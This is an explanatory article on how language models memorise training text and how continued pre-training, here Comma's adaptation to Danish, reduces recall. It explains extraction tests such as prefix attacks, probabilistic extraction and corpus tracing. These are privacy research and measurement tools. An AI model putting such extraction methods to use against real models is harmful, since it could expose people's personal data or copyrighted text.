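# Continued pre-training and the forgetting of memorised training text in language models

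## What do memorisation, forgetting and continued pre-training mean?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly producing a likely next word. It learns to do this from a training corpus that can run to trillions of words. Most of its output is new, but given the first lines of a software licence or a well-known chapter of the Bible, it may reproduce the original word for word for a paragraph or more. Researchers call this ability verbatim memorisation.

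Developers often train a finished model further on new text, such as another language, legal documents or last year's news. This is called continued pre-training. It changes the same numbers inside the model that store the text it memorised earlier, so the model may stop reproducing some of those passages. How many passages it stops reproducing, which ones, and whether they are really gone are separate questions, but the word "forgetting" tends to obscure the differences between them.

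People care about these questions because memorisation can be both harmful and useful. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks into privacy, copyright and test contamination. A model may reveal a person's address, and European law gives that person a right to have personal data erased. It may reproduce pages of a novel without the publisher's permission. It may score well on an exam because the questions and answers were in its training data. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, counts the ability to quote and to answer factual questions among the benefits of memorisation. A developer who adapts a model to Danish would therefore want it to forget the address but remember the date of the French Revolution.

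### Training in brief

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that fifty tokens averaged about 25 words in one large corpus of books, web pages and program code.

Pre-training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model takes in a stretch of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more likely in future. The weights are the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. When training ends, the model keeps no separate copy of the documents, so whatever it retains from them is in the weights. The learning rate sets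 how far each adjustment moves the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, which researchers can use to test the model as it was at that point.

Loss is the score for the forecasts. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and researchers average it over a text. Lower is better. Perplexity puts the same quantity on a scale that is easier to picture. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, define it as *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a passage has *m* tokens, and the model gave them the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$ as each came up, then

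$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_m}{m}$$

where *L* is the loss. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure at each step as if it had ten equally plausible tokens to choose from.

After this, chat assistants go through more training stages that use sample answers and human ratings. Continued pre-training, unlike those stages, returns to next-token prediction with new documents.

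### Teaching an English model Danish

Comma v0.1-2T is an English model with seven billion weights. Its developers trained it for two trillion tokens on text from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English documents. A Danish project then continued the training to produce DFM Decoder. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) report in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that this second run covered 30 billion tokens, 1.5% of the length of the first. Two-thirds of those tokens came from Dynaword, a Danish collection, and one-third from the Common Pile.

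Those shares are the data mixture. The English text from the first run is the original corpus, and the Danish text is the new corpus. The third of the mixture that still comes from the Common Pile is replay.

Developers use replay because a model that sees only the new language gets worse at the old one, sometimes drastically. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured this on a model with 405 million weights, small by present standards. They trained it on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text and then 200 billion tokens of German. Without replay, its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.17 to 3.56 (a perplexity of about 9 to about 35). When replay made up a quarter of the second run, that loss ended at 2.33 (a perplexity of about 10), and the loss on German was only slightly higher than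 without replay, at 1.16 instead of 1.11.

With a fixed training budget, every replayed token takes the place of a new one, and the right share of replay differs from case to case. *Krutrim LLM* (2025), written by the developers of a model for Indian languages, suggests starting with a quarter original text and three-quarters new, then changing the mix if the model forgets too much. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the model's losses to set the share instead. Their method compares the current loss on each old document in a pool with the loss under the original model. The documents whose loss has risen most are then considered alongside new text for the next batch. When they adapted a 12-billion-weight model to German, the replay share came out at 24%. Outsiders don't have the original corpus for many open models, so for the Qwen models they replayed another developer's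 data as a substitute.

The learning rate also matters. Developers usually lower it during pre-training, so by the end each adjustment to the weights is small. If the rate stays that low, the model learns the new language slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised it back to its earlier peak over the first 1% of the second run, then lowered it along a smooth curve to a tenth of that peak. Higher peaks improved the model's German but did more damage to its English, while keeping the rate at its old minimum did the least damage but also taught the least German. Gogoulou et al. (2023), in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*, likewise raised and then lowered the rate when they trained models across English, Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. But the Krutrim developers recommend starting at the rate where pre-training ended, and the DFM Decoder run used a low constant rate for two of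 its three stages and lowered it only in the last. Two runs with the same data mixture can therefore change the old weights by quite different amounts, so a result from one training recipe may not apply to another.

### Verbatim memorisation and what raises it

Many later studies build on Carlini and colleagues' definition of memorisation. A passage from the training corpus is split in two, and the model continues the first part, which is *k* tokens long, by choosing the most likely token at every step. If it reproduces the second part exactly, the passage is extractable with *k* tokens of context. In their example, the prompt "My phone number is" makes the model produce the digits that followed those words in the corpus. The test is still used, with various lengths. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses 16, 32 and 50 tokens, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization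 in Language Models* (2026) uses 32.

Memorisation concerns what a model's weights hold, whereas extraction concerns what a given prompt brings out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, stress that a failed extraction is no evidence that the passage was missing from the training data, or that the model failed to memorise it. Another prompt might have worked. A model can also complete a short or formulaic passage it has not memorised by guessing well, so most measures of verbatim recall require long matches.

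Language models are known to memorise more when they are larger, when the corpus contains more copies of a passage, and when the prompt is longer. Carlini and colleagues measured all three effects in 2022, using a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. A tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model reproduced verbatim. They had deliberately filled the test set with duplicated text, so the trend is more informative than the absolute percentages. The models reproduced passages with more copies more often, across a range from two copies to 900. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. To check that the bigger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to a model of similar size from another family, trained on a different corpus.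 It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the model that had trained on them.

Recent work confirms that larger models memorise more and that repetition increases memorisation. Wei and colleagues planted texts in the corpora of models with one billion and eight billion weights, and the larger models memorised them from fewer copies. They also found that a given number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to everything else. Xu and colleagues planted 500 book excerpts at 128 copies each. From a 50-token prompt, their eight-billion-weight model reproduced 248 of them exactly for 8,000 tokens, the length of a long short story. Their one-billion-weight model did no better than reproducing one excerpt for 7,000 tokens. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026)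 trained models to fill gaps in text as well as to continue it, and extraction again rose with the number of repetitions. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) also found more memorisation in larger models and with longer prompts. They warn that, in the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the usual test labels as memorised were common enough for the model to produce after unrelated prompts as well.

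These tendencies have exceptions. In the smaller models that Xu and colleagues trained, a short prompt from the very beginning of a training sequence brought out more memorised text than a long one. Repeated text is not always recalled either. The two Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion weights, were trained with a modified loss that skips selected tokens. According to *Apertus* (2025), neither model showed any memorisation of planted book passages, even those with 128 copies.

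### Three things called forgetting

Ibrahim and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean that a model has become worse at a kind of text, such as English prose. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting. Like Thede and colleagues, they measure forgetting with documents held back from training. A model can't have memorised those documents, so its average loss on them doesn't show whether it still remembers any particular passage it had memorised.

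Privacy researchers usually use "forgetting" to mean example-level forgetting. A particular training text is forgotten in this sense if, after more training, it has become harder to extract from the model or to detect from the model's behaviour.

Unlearning means deliberately removing the influence of chosen training data from a model, ideally so that the model ends up as if it had never seen the data.

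An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an English corpus the size of Comma's, about 464 billion tokens, contains a licence notice that appears in 10,000 files of program code and a private letter that somebody posted online and that is now on twenty web pages. A model trained on this corpus has memorised both. Its developers then continue pre-training it with the Danish recipe, which uses 30 billion tokens, a third of them replay.

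Ten billion tokens of replay is only about 2% of the original corpus. If the replayed documents are a random sample, they will include some 200 copies of the licence, but there is a nearly two-in-three chance that they won't include the letter at all. So the developers may well find that the model's loss on fresh English text has hardly changed and that it still reproduces the licence word for word, but that it no longer reproduces the letter. Replay would then have preserved the model's general ability to predict English, and its memory of the licence because so many copies were replayed, but done next to nothing to prevent it from forgetting the letter.

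Without the replay, the loss on English rises steeply, as it did in the German experiment, and the model's English becomes clumsy. Given the first lines of the licence, the model might still recite the rest, because a text that occurred 10,000 times can remain easy to continue even when English in general has become hard. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models behave this way, but the definitions allow it, so a rise in average loss is a poor measure of the forgetting of memorised text.

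If the writer of the letter asks the developers to erase it, the task becomes deliberate removal. The developers would adjust the weights to remove that one letter, and they would count it as a failure if the model also forgot the licence or lost its English. The Danish run did not target the letter, even though the model stopped producing it. The run also met a lower standard, because the developers know only that one prompt no longer produces the letter. A longer opening, such as its first two paragraphs instead of its first line, might still make the model produce the rest.

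## How is verbatim recall measured?

To test whether the Danish run made the model forget the letter, researchers must choose what prompt to use, how many outputs to collect, and how much of the letter the model must reproduce to count as remembering it. They make these choices differently, and two reasonable choices can give opposite answers about the same model.

### Recovering the text that comes next

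The strictest common test, defined by Carlini and colleagues, prompts the model with the opening of a training passage (a prefix attack) and generates the continuation by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). A single wrong token counts as a failure. A typical version uses 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation.

Measured recall depends on where in the document the prompt comes from. Xu and colleagues found that their models recalled far less when the prompt began partway into a training sequence instead of at its start. Longer prompts recovered some of the loss but never all of it. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to prompt both models with the same passages. A recall rate measured on document openings also doesn't apply to passages in the middle.

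Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage that the model would sometimes produce if tokens were chosen at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a training passage on which the 12-billion-weight Pythia model gets the first 36 tokens right. The correct next token is only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chooses a different one and never returns to the passage. If it had chosen the correct token there, it would have got all the later ones right too. Chat services usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Sampling this way from the 40 most likely tokens at each step gave the model a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on any one attempt.

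They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability, an approach they call probabilistic extraction. Let *r* be the chance that one attempt reproduces the passage. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is $(1-r)^n$, so to see the passage at least once with probability *q*, one needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

attempts. With *r* = 0.162, four attempts give an even chance of success and 14 give a 90% chance. Nobody has to run them, because the researcher can feed the true passage through the model once and multiply together the probabilities of its tokens.

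Under greedy decoding, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from its training corpus. With enough random attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. The choice of test can also change which of two models has the higher rate. A one-billion-weight Pythia model had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo, a slightly larger model trained on the same corpus, but a lower rate with random attempts, for any given number of attempts.

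The greedy test can misstate how much a model has forgotten. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99. When sampled, it produces the passage about 60% of the time. If further training lowers each probability to 0.51, the chance of producing the passage falls below one in a hundred trillion, but each correct token is still the most likely one, so the greedy test detects no forgetting. Conversely, a tiny change that pushes one correct token into second place looks like complete forgetting. The probability of the whole passage reflects the size of the change in both cases.

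A researcher who wants a yes or no from a probability has to set a cut-off. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) requires a probability of at least 0.1% for a 50-token ending, which works out at about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. One can also relax the demand for a perfect copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allows up to five token edits, so that a changed name or a missing comma doesn't make a failure of an otherwise faithful copy. (Two further scores need no reproduced text at all: exposure, which measures how easily a model guesses a planted canary, and membership inference, which asks whether a text was in the training data.)

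### Searching the whole corpus

All these tests compare the model's output only with the document the prompt came from, so they miss text memorised from other documents. For example, a model prompted with the opening of one program file may continue with a licence notice that appears in many other files. To detect such text, researchers have to search all of the model's training data.

Barmina and colleagues built a program for this, SimpleTrace, which follows the published method of an earlier tool, OLMoTrace. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the program checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the list, then repeats the check on the half where it belongs. A corpus of 464 billion tokens takes about 39 steps. If the phrase isn't there, one of the entries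 next to where it would be shares the longest opening with it, so a failed lookup still gives the longest partial match.

Tracing an output then takes four steps:

1. At every token of the output, the program finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. It throws out stretches that lie inside longer ones and stretches shorter than four tokens. Those that remain are the maximal matching spans.
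2. It multiplies together how common each token in a span is and keeps only the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens of output. This removes stock phrases. Long spans tend to survive, because each extra token makes the product smaller.
3. For each span it fetches up to ten training documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It joins overlapping spans, but only if the joined text also occurs somewhere in the corpus.

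The program also looks up the output as a whole. In a test with 360 queries copied from the three corpora in the study, it found the exact text every time and the source document in 357 cases. In the other three, more than ten documents contained the text, and the program fetched others. A match therefore shows directly that the text is in the corpus, without relying on an estimate. This method requires the developer to have published the entire corpus and somebody to index it. The index for Dolma 3, the corpus of the model OLMo 3, takes up 52 terabytes, and building it took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

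### Four scores from one search

Barmina and colleagues turn these matches into several scores. For each output *g*, let *L(g)* be the length in tokens of its longest span in the corpus. Over *N* outputs,

$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{outputs found in full in a training document}}{N}$$

$$\text{R50} = \frac{\text{outputs with } L(g) \ge 50}{N}, \qquad \text{ALS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} L(g)$$

FMR is the full match ratio and ALS is the average longest span. R50 excludes spans of one repeated phrase, because a model stuck in a loop can match a repetitive web page without recalling anything of interest.

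Near-verbatim recall, or NVR, allows for small differences. The program takes an output and one of the documents it fetched, finds the blocks of words they share, joins blocks separated by small gaps and drops the short ones. It then does this again with larger limits. The score for the pair is

$$\text{NVR}(g,d) = \frac{\text{words of } g \text{ in the blocks that remain}}{\text{words in } g}$$

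and the reported figure is the average over all pairs of outputs and fetched documents. The limits grow with the output. For an output of 60 words, the first round bridges gaps of one word and drops blocks shorter than 9 words, and the second bridges gaps of up to 5 words and drops blocks shorter than 21.

These scores can conflict. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model the first 50 tokens of a program file, and the model writes 60 more (for simplicity, each token is one word). The model's first 52 tokens match a licence notice that appears in thousands of other files. The 53rd is a wrong name, and the last seven match the notice again. But the prompted file continues with a different licence, to which the model gives a probability of 2%.

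| Measure | Result for this output |
|---|---|
| Exact continuation of the prompted file | Fail |
| Probabilistic extraction | 2% per attempt; 149 attempts for a 95% chance |
| FMR | Counts as 0, because of the wrong name |
| R50 | Counts as 1 |
| Longest span, for ALS | 52 tokens |
| NVR with a file that contains the notice | 59 of 60 words, about 0.98 |
| NVR averaged over the fetched documents | 0.49 |

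In the last row, the search finds two spans, one of 52 tokens and one of seven, and fetches ten documents for each. If the seven-token span is a common legal phrase, its ten documents may contain nothing else from the notice. A block of seven words is too short to keep, so those documents would score 0 and halve the average. A low NVR can therefore mean that the model reproduced little, or that it reproduced a lot alongside a few common phrases.

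The first row alone suggests that the model reproduced no training text, but R50 counts the same output as a long verbatim copy. Both results are correct, because the exact test checks whether the model has copied a particular document, while R50 measures how much training text it outputs from any source. Barmina and colleagues found that between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs in their prefix attacks contained a span of at least 50 tokens copied from the training text, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document in the prompt, so most of the long matches came from elsewhere in that text.

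FMR counts an output as a full match only if all of it occurs in the corpus, which is much more likely for short outputs than for long ones. If a model writes "Thank you!" and stops, that counts as a full match. Most of the full matches that Barmina and colleagues got from ordinary sentences were short outputs like this, so they also report FMR50, which requires at least 50 tokens.

### When is a match just a coincidence?

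A model can produce a short match by chance, so a measure of verbatim recall needs a minimum match length. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) argues that five words are too few to tell memorisation from coincidence.

Cooper and colleagues measured how quickly coincidental matches become rarer as the text to be reproduced gets longer. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights and a public training corpus, and took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that corpus. For comparison, they took 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024, after the model's training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage, and it had to produce the next 10 or 50.

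With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. The rate for unseen passages was 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was no better than what the model achieves by predicting well. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. The latter represents one passage out of 5,000, which turned out to contain text from before the cut-off. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence of memorisation in this kind of test, but the test may miss many memorised passages that the model can't reproduce for 50 tokens without an error.

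Cooper and colleagues go further and use unseen passages to set the cut-off. They compute the model's probability for every ending and choose the cut-off that only about 0.1% of unseen passages exceed. They then take the percentage of training passages above it and subtract that 0.1%. On this measure, the memorisation rate is 2.64% for 50-token endings and only 1.06% for 10-token endings, although the raw rate of reproduction is ten times higher for the 10-token endings.

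The same idea separates memorisation from extraction for whole books. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers set their cut-off using a novel that Dan Brown published in 2025, too late to be in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. By that cut-off, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But the cut-off was a probability of $10^{-21}$, and only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. If continued pre-training moved a passage from the 12.3% into the rest of the 68.5%, a prefix attack would count it as forgotten, even though the probabilities would still show that the model had trained on it.

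A 50-token match is harder to interpret when the program searches a whole corpus, because an output could match by accident in billions of places instead of one. Barmina and colleagues took the 50-token minimum from earlier work and did not calibrate it with unseen text of the same length. As a rough check, they traced their prompts, which were sentences that do not occur in the training data. The longest match averaged between 6.5 and 8 tokens and never exceeded 49. But most of these sentences were only 11 to 15 tokens long, while the outputs ran to as many as 256, so the check is little help in estimating how often a long output would match 50 tokens by chance. It does show that several tokens of any ALS figure are chance matches.

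Near-copies in the training data also make verbatim recall hard to measure. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes an experiment in which researchers found passages a model could complete verbatim, deleted them from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted every sequence that shared even a short run of tokens with those passages, the figure dropped to about 1%. Some of the surviving completions came from slightly different copies that the first deletion had missed. Others didn't require memorisation, because any competent model continues "Part I, Part II, Part III" with "Part IV". Liu also describes the reverse experiment, in which a model trained briefly on garbled versions of a new text, which share no run of tokens with it, can then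 complete the original verbatim. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, confirmed that models can complete text verbatim without having seen it in that exact form. They replaced a small part of the ordinary training data of a 1.5-billion-weight model with texts made for the experiment. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, none of which had appeared verbatim in its training data.

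Cooper and colleagues argue persuasively that extraction is still useful evidence of memorisation. A model that has seen a passage with one comma changed has seen the passage, so the deletion experiment mainly shows that exact deletion is a poor way to remove a text. But a model that had never seen the exact passages could still complete a good share of them, so developers shouldn't expect the score to fall to zero after continued pre-training, even if forgetting is complete. The proper comparison is with a model trained without the passages, which hardly anyone can afford to train.

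### What comes out without an attack

A prefix attack shows what a model can reproduce when given the opening of a training document, which most users don't supply. Barmina and colleagues therefore also tested the same models with no prompt, with a single common word such as "The", with everyday sentences, and with sentences from sources that resembled the training data but were not part of it. They removed any prompt sentences that occurred in the corpus so that no ordinary prompt could accidentally act as a prefix attack.

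Everyday sentences led to a span of 50 tokens or more in less than 1% of outputs. Sentences close to the training data did so in 1.4% to 2.8%, far below the rates under prefix attacks. With no prompt, however, 41.4% of OLMo 3's outputs contained such a span, compared with 9.0% under the prefix attack. Much of this text was coding exercises and program code, but neither code nor heavily repeated text explains the whole gap. For spans with fewer than ten copies in the corpus, the rates were 30.0% without a prompt and 4.4% under the prefix attack, and among outputs in natural language they were 8.7% and 6.3%. A prefix attack on randomly chosen documents therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much training text a model will output.

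To put the two kinds of test on one scale, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score. If *p* is the value of some measure in an ordinary setting and *c* is the value of the same measure under the prefix attack, then

$$\text{propensity score} = \frac{p}{p+c}$$

A score of 0 means that the model recalled nothing in the ordinary setting, and 0.5 means that it recalled equal amounts in both settings. OLMo 3 without a prompt had an NVR of 0.0249, compared with 0.0085 under attack, giving a score of 0.74.

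This score can be a badly misleading measure of forgetting. For example, a model with an R50 of 2% for ordinary prompts and 8% for prefix attacks has a propensity score of 0.2. If continued pre-training lowers those figures to 0.5% and 2%, the model reproduces a quarter as much training text in both settings, but its score is still 0.2. If only the prefix-attack figure fell, from 8% to 2%, the score would rise to 0.5, suggesting that the model had become leakier, even though users would see as much training text as before.

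The score is also unstable when *p* and *c* are small. With *p* = 0.002 and *c* = 0.004, the score is 0.33, and adding 0.001 to *p* raises it to 0.43. When both values are ten times larger, the same addition raises it only from 0.33 to 0.34. Barmina and colleagues recommend reading the score together with *p* and *c*, and those two numbers are what matter in a before-and-after comparison.

### Comparing a model before and after

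Some documents are much easier to recall than others. If the original model were prompted with licence headers and the retrained model with novels, the difference in recall would reflect the prompts and not the training. Researchers therefore give both models the same prompts and measure the change in recall for each prompt.

Barmina and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. The 10,000 outputs are not independent, because when OLMo 3 reproduced the true continuation of a prompt at least once, it did so in about seven of the ten outputs on average. Treating each output as a separate trial would make the result look far more certain than it is.

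The researchers estimate uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples their own data. They draw 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For each prompt drawn, they include all ten of its outputs from both models. They then calculate the difference between the models and repeat the procedure 10,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. If it doesn't include zero, they call the difference significant. When the models generate text without a prompt, the outputs can't be paired, so the researchers resample each model's outputs separately.

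Cooper and colleagues also pair their comparisons, and they set each model's cut-off according to how well that model predicts unseen text. Studies of continued pre-training could do the same. Without this adjustment, a model that had become worse at English in general would assign lower probabilities to everything, and would seem to have forgotten particular passages.

Their results also show how much the conclusion can depend on the cut-off. They compared OLMo 2 models with 13 and 32 billion weights on the same 5,000 passages. With the cut-off set so that 0.1% of unseen passages exceed it, the larger model had memorised 0.02 percentage points more of the passages (interval −0.31 to 0.35), which was not a significant difference. With a looser cut-off that 10% of unseen passages exceed, the difference was 3.40 points (interval 2.71 to 4.10). Finding no significant difference at one cut-off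 is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Even a narrow interval from resampling prompts shows only how much the result might vary with other documents from the same corpus. It can't show how much the result would change if the developers repeated the continued pre-training with the data in a different order or at a different learning rate, because there is only one retrained model to test.

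## Does continued pre-training reduce recall of the original corpus?

Continued pre-training slightly reduced recall of the original corpus in the one case that researchers have measured against complete training corpora, that of Comma and its Danish descendant, DFM Decoder. In June 2026, Barmina and colleagues concluded that DFM Decoder was progressively losing its ability to reproduce the Common Pile. Later that year they repeated the test with a hundred times as many outputs, and in the revised paper they call the reduction modest.

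### How far the Danish run could move the weights

A model presumably forgets more when new training moves its weights further, and the Danish run used a low learning rate. The developers' model card, *DFM-Decoder-open-v0-7b-pt*, reports three stages of about ten billion tokens each, with a learning rate that never rose above 0.00001. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that Comma's learning rate had peaked at 0.002, 200 times higher.

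The Danish developers used smaller batches, so they made about 76,000 weight updates, compared with 239,000 in Comma's original training. But the sum of the learning rate over all updates, a crude measure of how far training could have moved the weights, was well under 1% of the sum for the original run.

It was still enough to teach the model some Danish. The model's average score on a set of Danish tests rose from 24.2 to 37.4, while its average on English tests fell from 51.6 to 50.1. DFM Decoder therefore handles English nearly as well as Comma, so a collapse in its English ability can't by itself explain a loss of memorised English text.

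The developers took the replayed third of the data from the sources used in Comma's final "cool-down", in the same proportions, rather than sampling the original corpus at random. During the cool-down, which was the last 4% of the original training steps, Kandpal and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero and trained only on sources they considered high in quality. The Danish run therefore repeated the kinds of text Comma was trained on last and left out other sources. Barmina and colleagues, however, sampled the documents for their test prompts from the whole corpus, so the overall results average over replayed and non-replayed sources.

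### A large drop that shrank

In June, Barmina and colleagues ran prefix attacks on each model, giving it the openings of 100 Common Pile documents and having it write one greedy continuation for each. For the revision, they used 1,000 openings and sampled ten continuations for each.

| Measure | June: Comma → DFM Decoder | Fall | Revision: Comma → DFM Decoder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVR | 0.0321 → 0.0239 | 26% | 0.0291 → 0.0260 | 10% |
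| ALS (tokens) | 50.4 → 40.8 | 19% | 32.5 → 30.2 | 7% |
| FMR | 2% → 0% | 100% | 0.56% → 0.37% | 34%, not significant |
| R50 | – | – | 13.6% → 11.4% | 16% |
| Reproduces the true next 50 tokens | – | – | 2.15% → 1.93% | 10% |

The difference in full match ratio looks like the most dramatic result from June, but it could easily be due to chance. Two of Comma's 100 outputs occurred in full in a training document, and none of DFM Decoder's 100 did. If the Danish training had made no difference, each of the two matches would be equally likely to come from either model, so both would come from the same model about half the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.5. With samples of this size, it would have taken six matches against none to bring the p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

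The June drop in NVR was also uncertain. In the revision, the estimated change is −0.0030, with a 95% interval from −0.0056 to −0.0005, or about 0.0025 either way. With a tenth as many prompts, the interval would be roughly √10 times as wide, or about 0.008 either way, which is about the size of the entire June drop of 0.0082.

The same calculation doesn't explain away the June drop in ALS, which was 9.5 tokens. Still, a few outputs may account for much of the drop, because a single 250-token match adds 2.5 tokens to an average over 100 outputs, and a model that always picks the most likely token gets stuck in repetitive loops more easily than one that samples.

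In June the researchers also suggested that the Danish training had turned verbatim memorisation into a weaker, near-verbatim kind. For sentences that resembled the training data, the propensity score based on full matches had fallen from 0.5 to 0, while the score based on NVR had risen from 0.15 to 0.28. The fall was calculated from only four full matches by Comma, two after such sentences and two under the prefix attack. The rise came partly from an increase in NVR after such sentences, from 0.0058 to 0.0093. That increase disappeared with 1,000 prompts, where NVR went from 0.0034 to 0.0029 and the interval for the difference includes zero.

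A small loss remains after the revision. According to the intervals, NVR fell by 2% to 19% of Comma's level and ALS by 4% to 9%. The prefix attacks therefore detected some forgetting, but they make it very unlikely that the Danish run erased a large part of what Comma could reproduce.

The percentages differ between measures partly because of how the measures work. Any ALS figure includes some chance matches. Comma's continuations of everyday sentences seldom copy anything long, but their ALS was still about 14 tokens. If chance also accounts for 14 tokens of the ALS measured under attack, the rest fell by 12%, not 7%. R50 has a sharp threshold, so a copy that shrinks from 55 tokens to 45 is no longer counted. The share of outputs with a match of at least 20 tokens fell by only 5%, from 53.5% to 51.0%.

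On the strictest test, recall hardly changed. Comma reproduced the true next 50 tokens of the prompted document in 2.15% of outputs (interval 1.35 to 3.01) and DFM Decoder in 1.93% (1.17 to 2.76). Comma did so at least once in ten attempts for 3.1% of prompts, and DFM Decoder for 2.9%. Among documents reproduced at least once, Comma succeeded in 6.9 of ten attempts on average and DFM Decoder in 6.7. These are net figures, so DFM Decoder may have lost a few more documents than the difference shows and gained others.

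R50 fell by 2.2 percentage points, while true continuations fell by only 0.2. Most of the long copies that disappeared were therefore something other than exact continuations of the prompt, such as passages from elsewhere in the corpus or copies that began a few words late.

### Rare text and prose declined more

For every output with a match of at least 50 tokens, Barmina and colleagues counted how often the first 50 tokens of its longest match occur in the corpus. Combining their breakdown with the R50 figures gives the share of all outputs in each group. The published percentages are rounded, so the falls are approximate.

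| Copies in the corpus | Comma | DFM Decoder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 30% |
| 2 to 9 | 3.3% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 10 to 99 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 100 or more | 5.4% | 4.9% | 10% |

Recall of single-copy passages fell about three times as much as recall of passages with a hundred copies. Barmina and colleagues also report R50 with intervals for single-copy passages. It fell by about a quarter, from 5.1% (4.3 to 5.9) to 3.9% (3.2 to 4.6). Both rates are higher than those in the table, presumably because they count a rare match even when it isn't the longest in its output.

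The breakdown for true continuations is less informative because so few documents had many copies. Of the 1,000 test passages, 938 occurred once in the corpus, and Comma reproduced them in 0.9% of attempts and DFM Decoder in 0.8%. Another 36 had between two and nine copies, and the rate fell from 1.1% to 0.6%, a change from about four outputs to two. The remaining 26 had ten or more copies. Comma reproduced these in 48.5% of attempts and DFM Decoder in 45.0%, and they accounted for about three-fifths of all successes for both models. If Comma could recite a private letter with twenty copies on the web, DFM Decoder most likely still could.

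"One copy" here means one copy in the corpus, which the model may encounter more than once during training. Comma was trained on the average text in its corpus more than four times, and Kandpal and colleagues report as many as 16 passes over some sources. They removed duplicate documents, but only when two documents shared more than 90% of their short word sequences. A filter like that would not remove a licence notice repeated at the top of thousands of otherwise different files.

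Copying also fell more for ordinary prose than for program code. About 47% of both models' outputs under attack were code or looked like it. Among the rest, the share with a long copy fell from 7.9% to 5.5%, a relative drop of 30%. Together with the overall figures, this implies that the share among code-like outputs fell only from about 20% to 18%. The intervals for prose are wide and overlap (6.2% to 9.7% and 4.1% to 7.0%), so the size of the difference between prose and code is uncertain. But code and boilerplate make up most of what the models still reproduce. Barmina and colleagues inspected 77 of DFM Decoder's longest matches from the prefix attack, and all but six were code, licence notices or repetitive loops.

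### Without a prompt, the model writes Danish

The change was by far the largest when the researchers gave the models no prompt. The share of outputs with a long copy from the Common Pile fell from 17.7% for Comma to 1.9% for DFM Decoder, and ALS fell from 35.8 tokens to 10.3. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that DFM Decoder had forgotten roughly nine-tenths of what Comma reproduced.

Much of this drop comes from a switch to Danish, which made up two-thirds of the text in DFM Decoder's latest training. The model received only the marker for the start of a document, so nothing in the input set the language. Danish output can't match an English corpus for more than a few tokens. When Barmina and colleagues searched the Danish corpus instead, they found a long copy in 11.0% of DFM Decoder's unprompted outputs. If few outputs match both corpora, about 13% contained a long stretch of training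 text from one or the other, compared with 17.7% for Comma, and testing only for English leaks would have missed most of DFM Decoder's copying.

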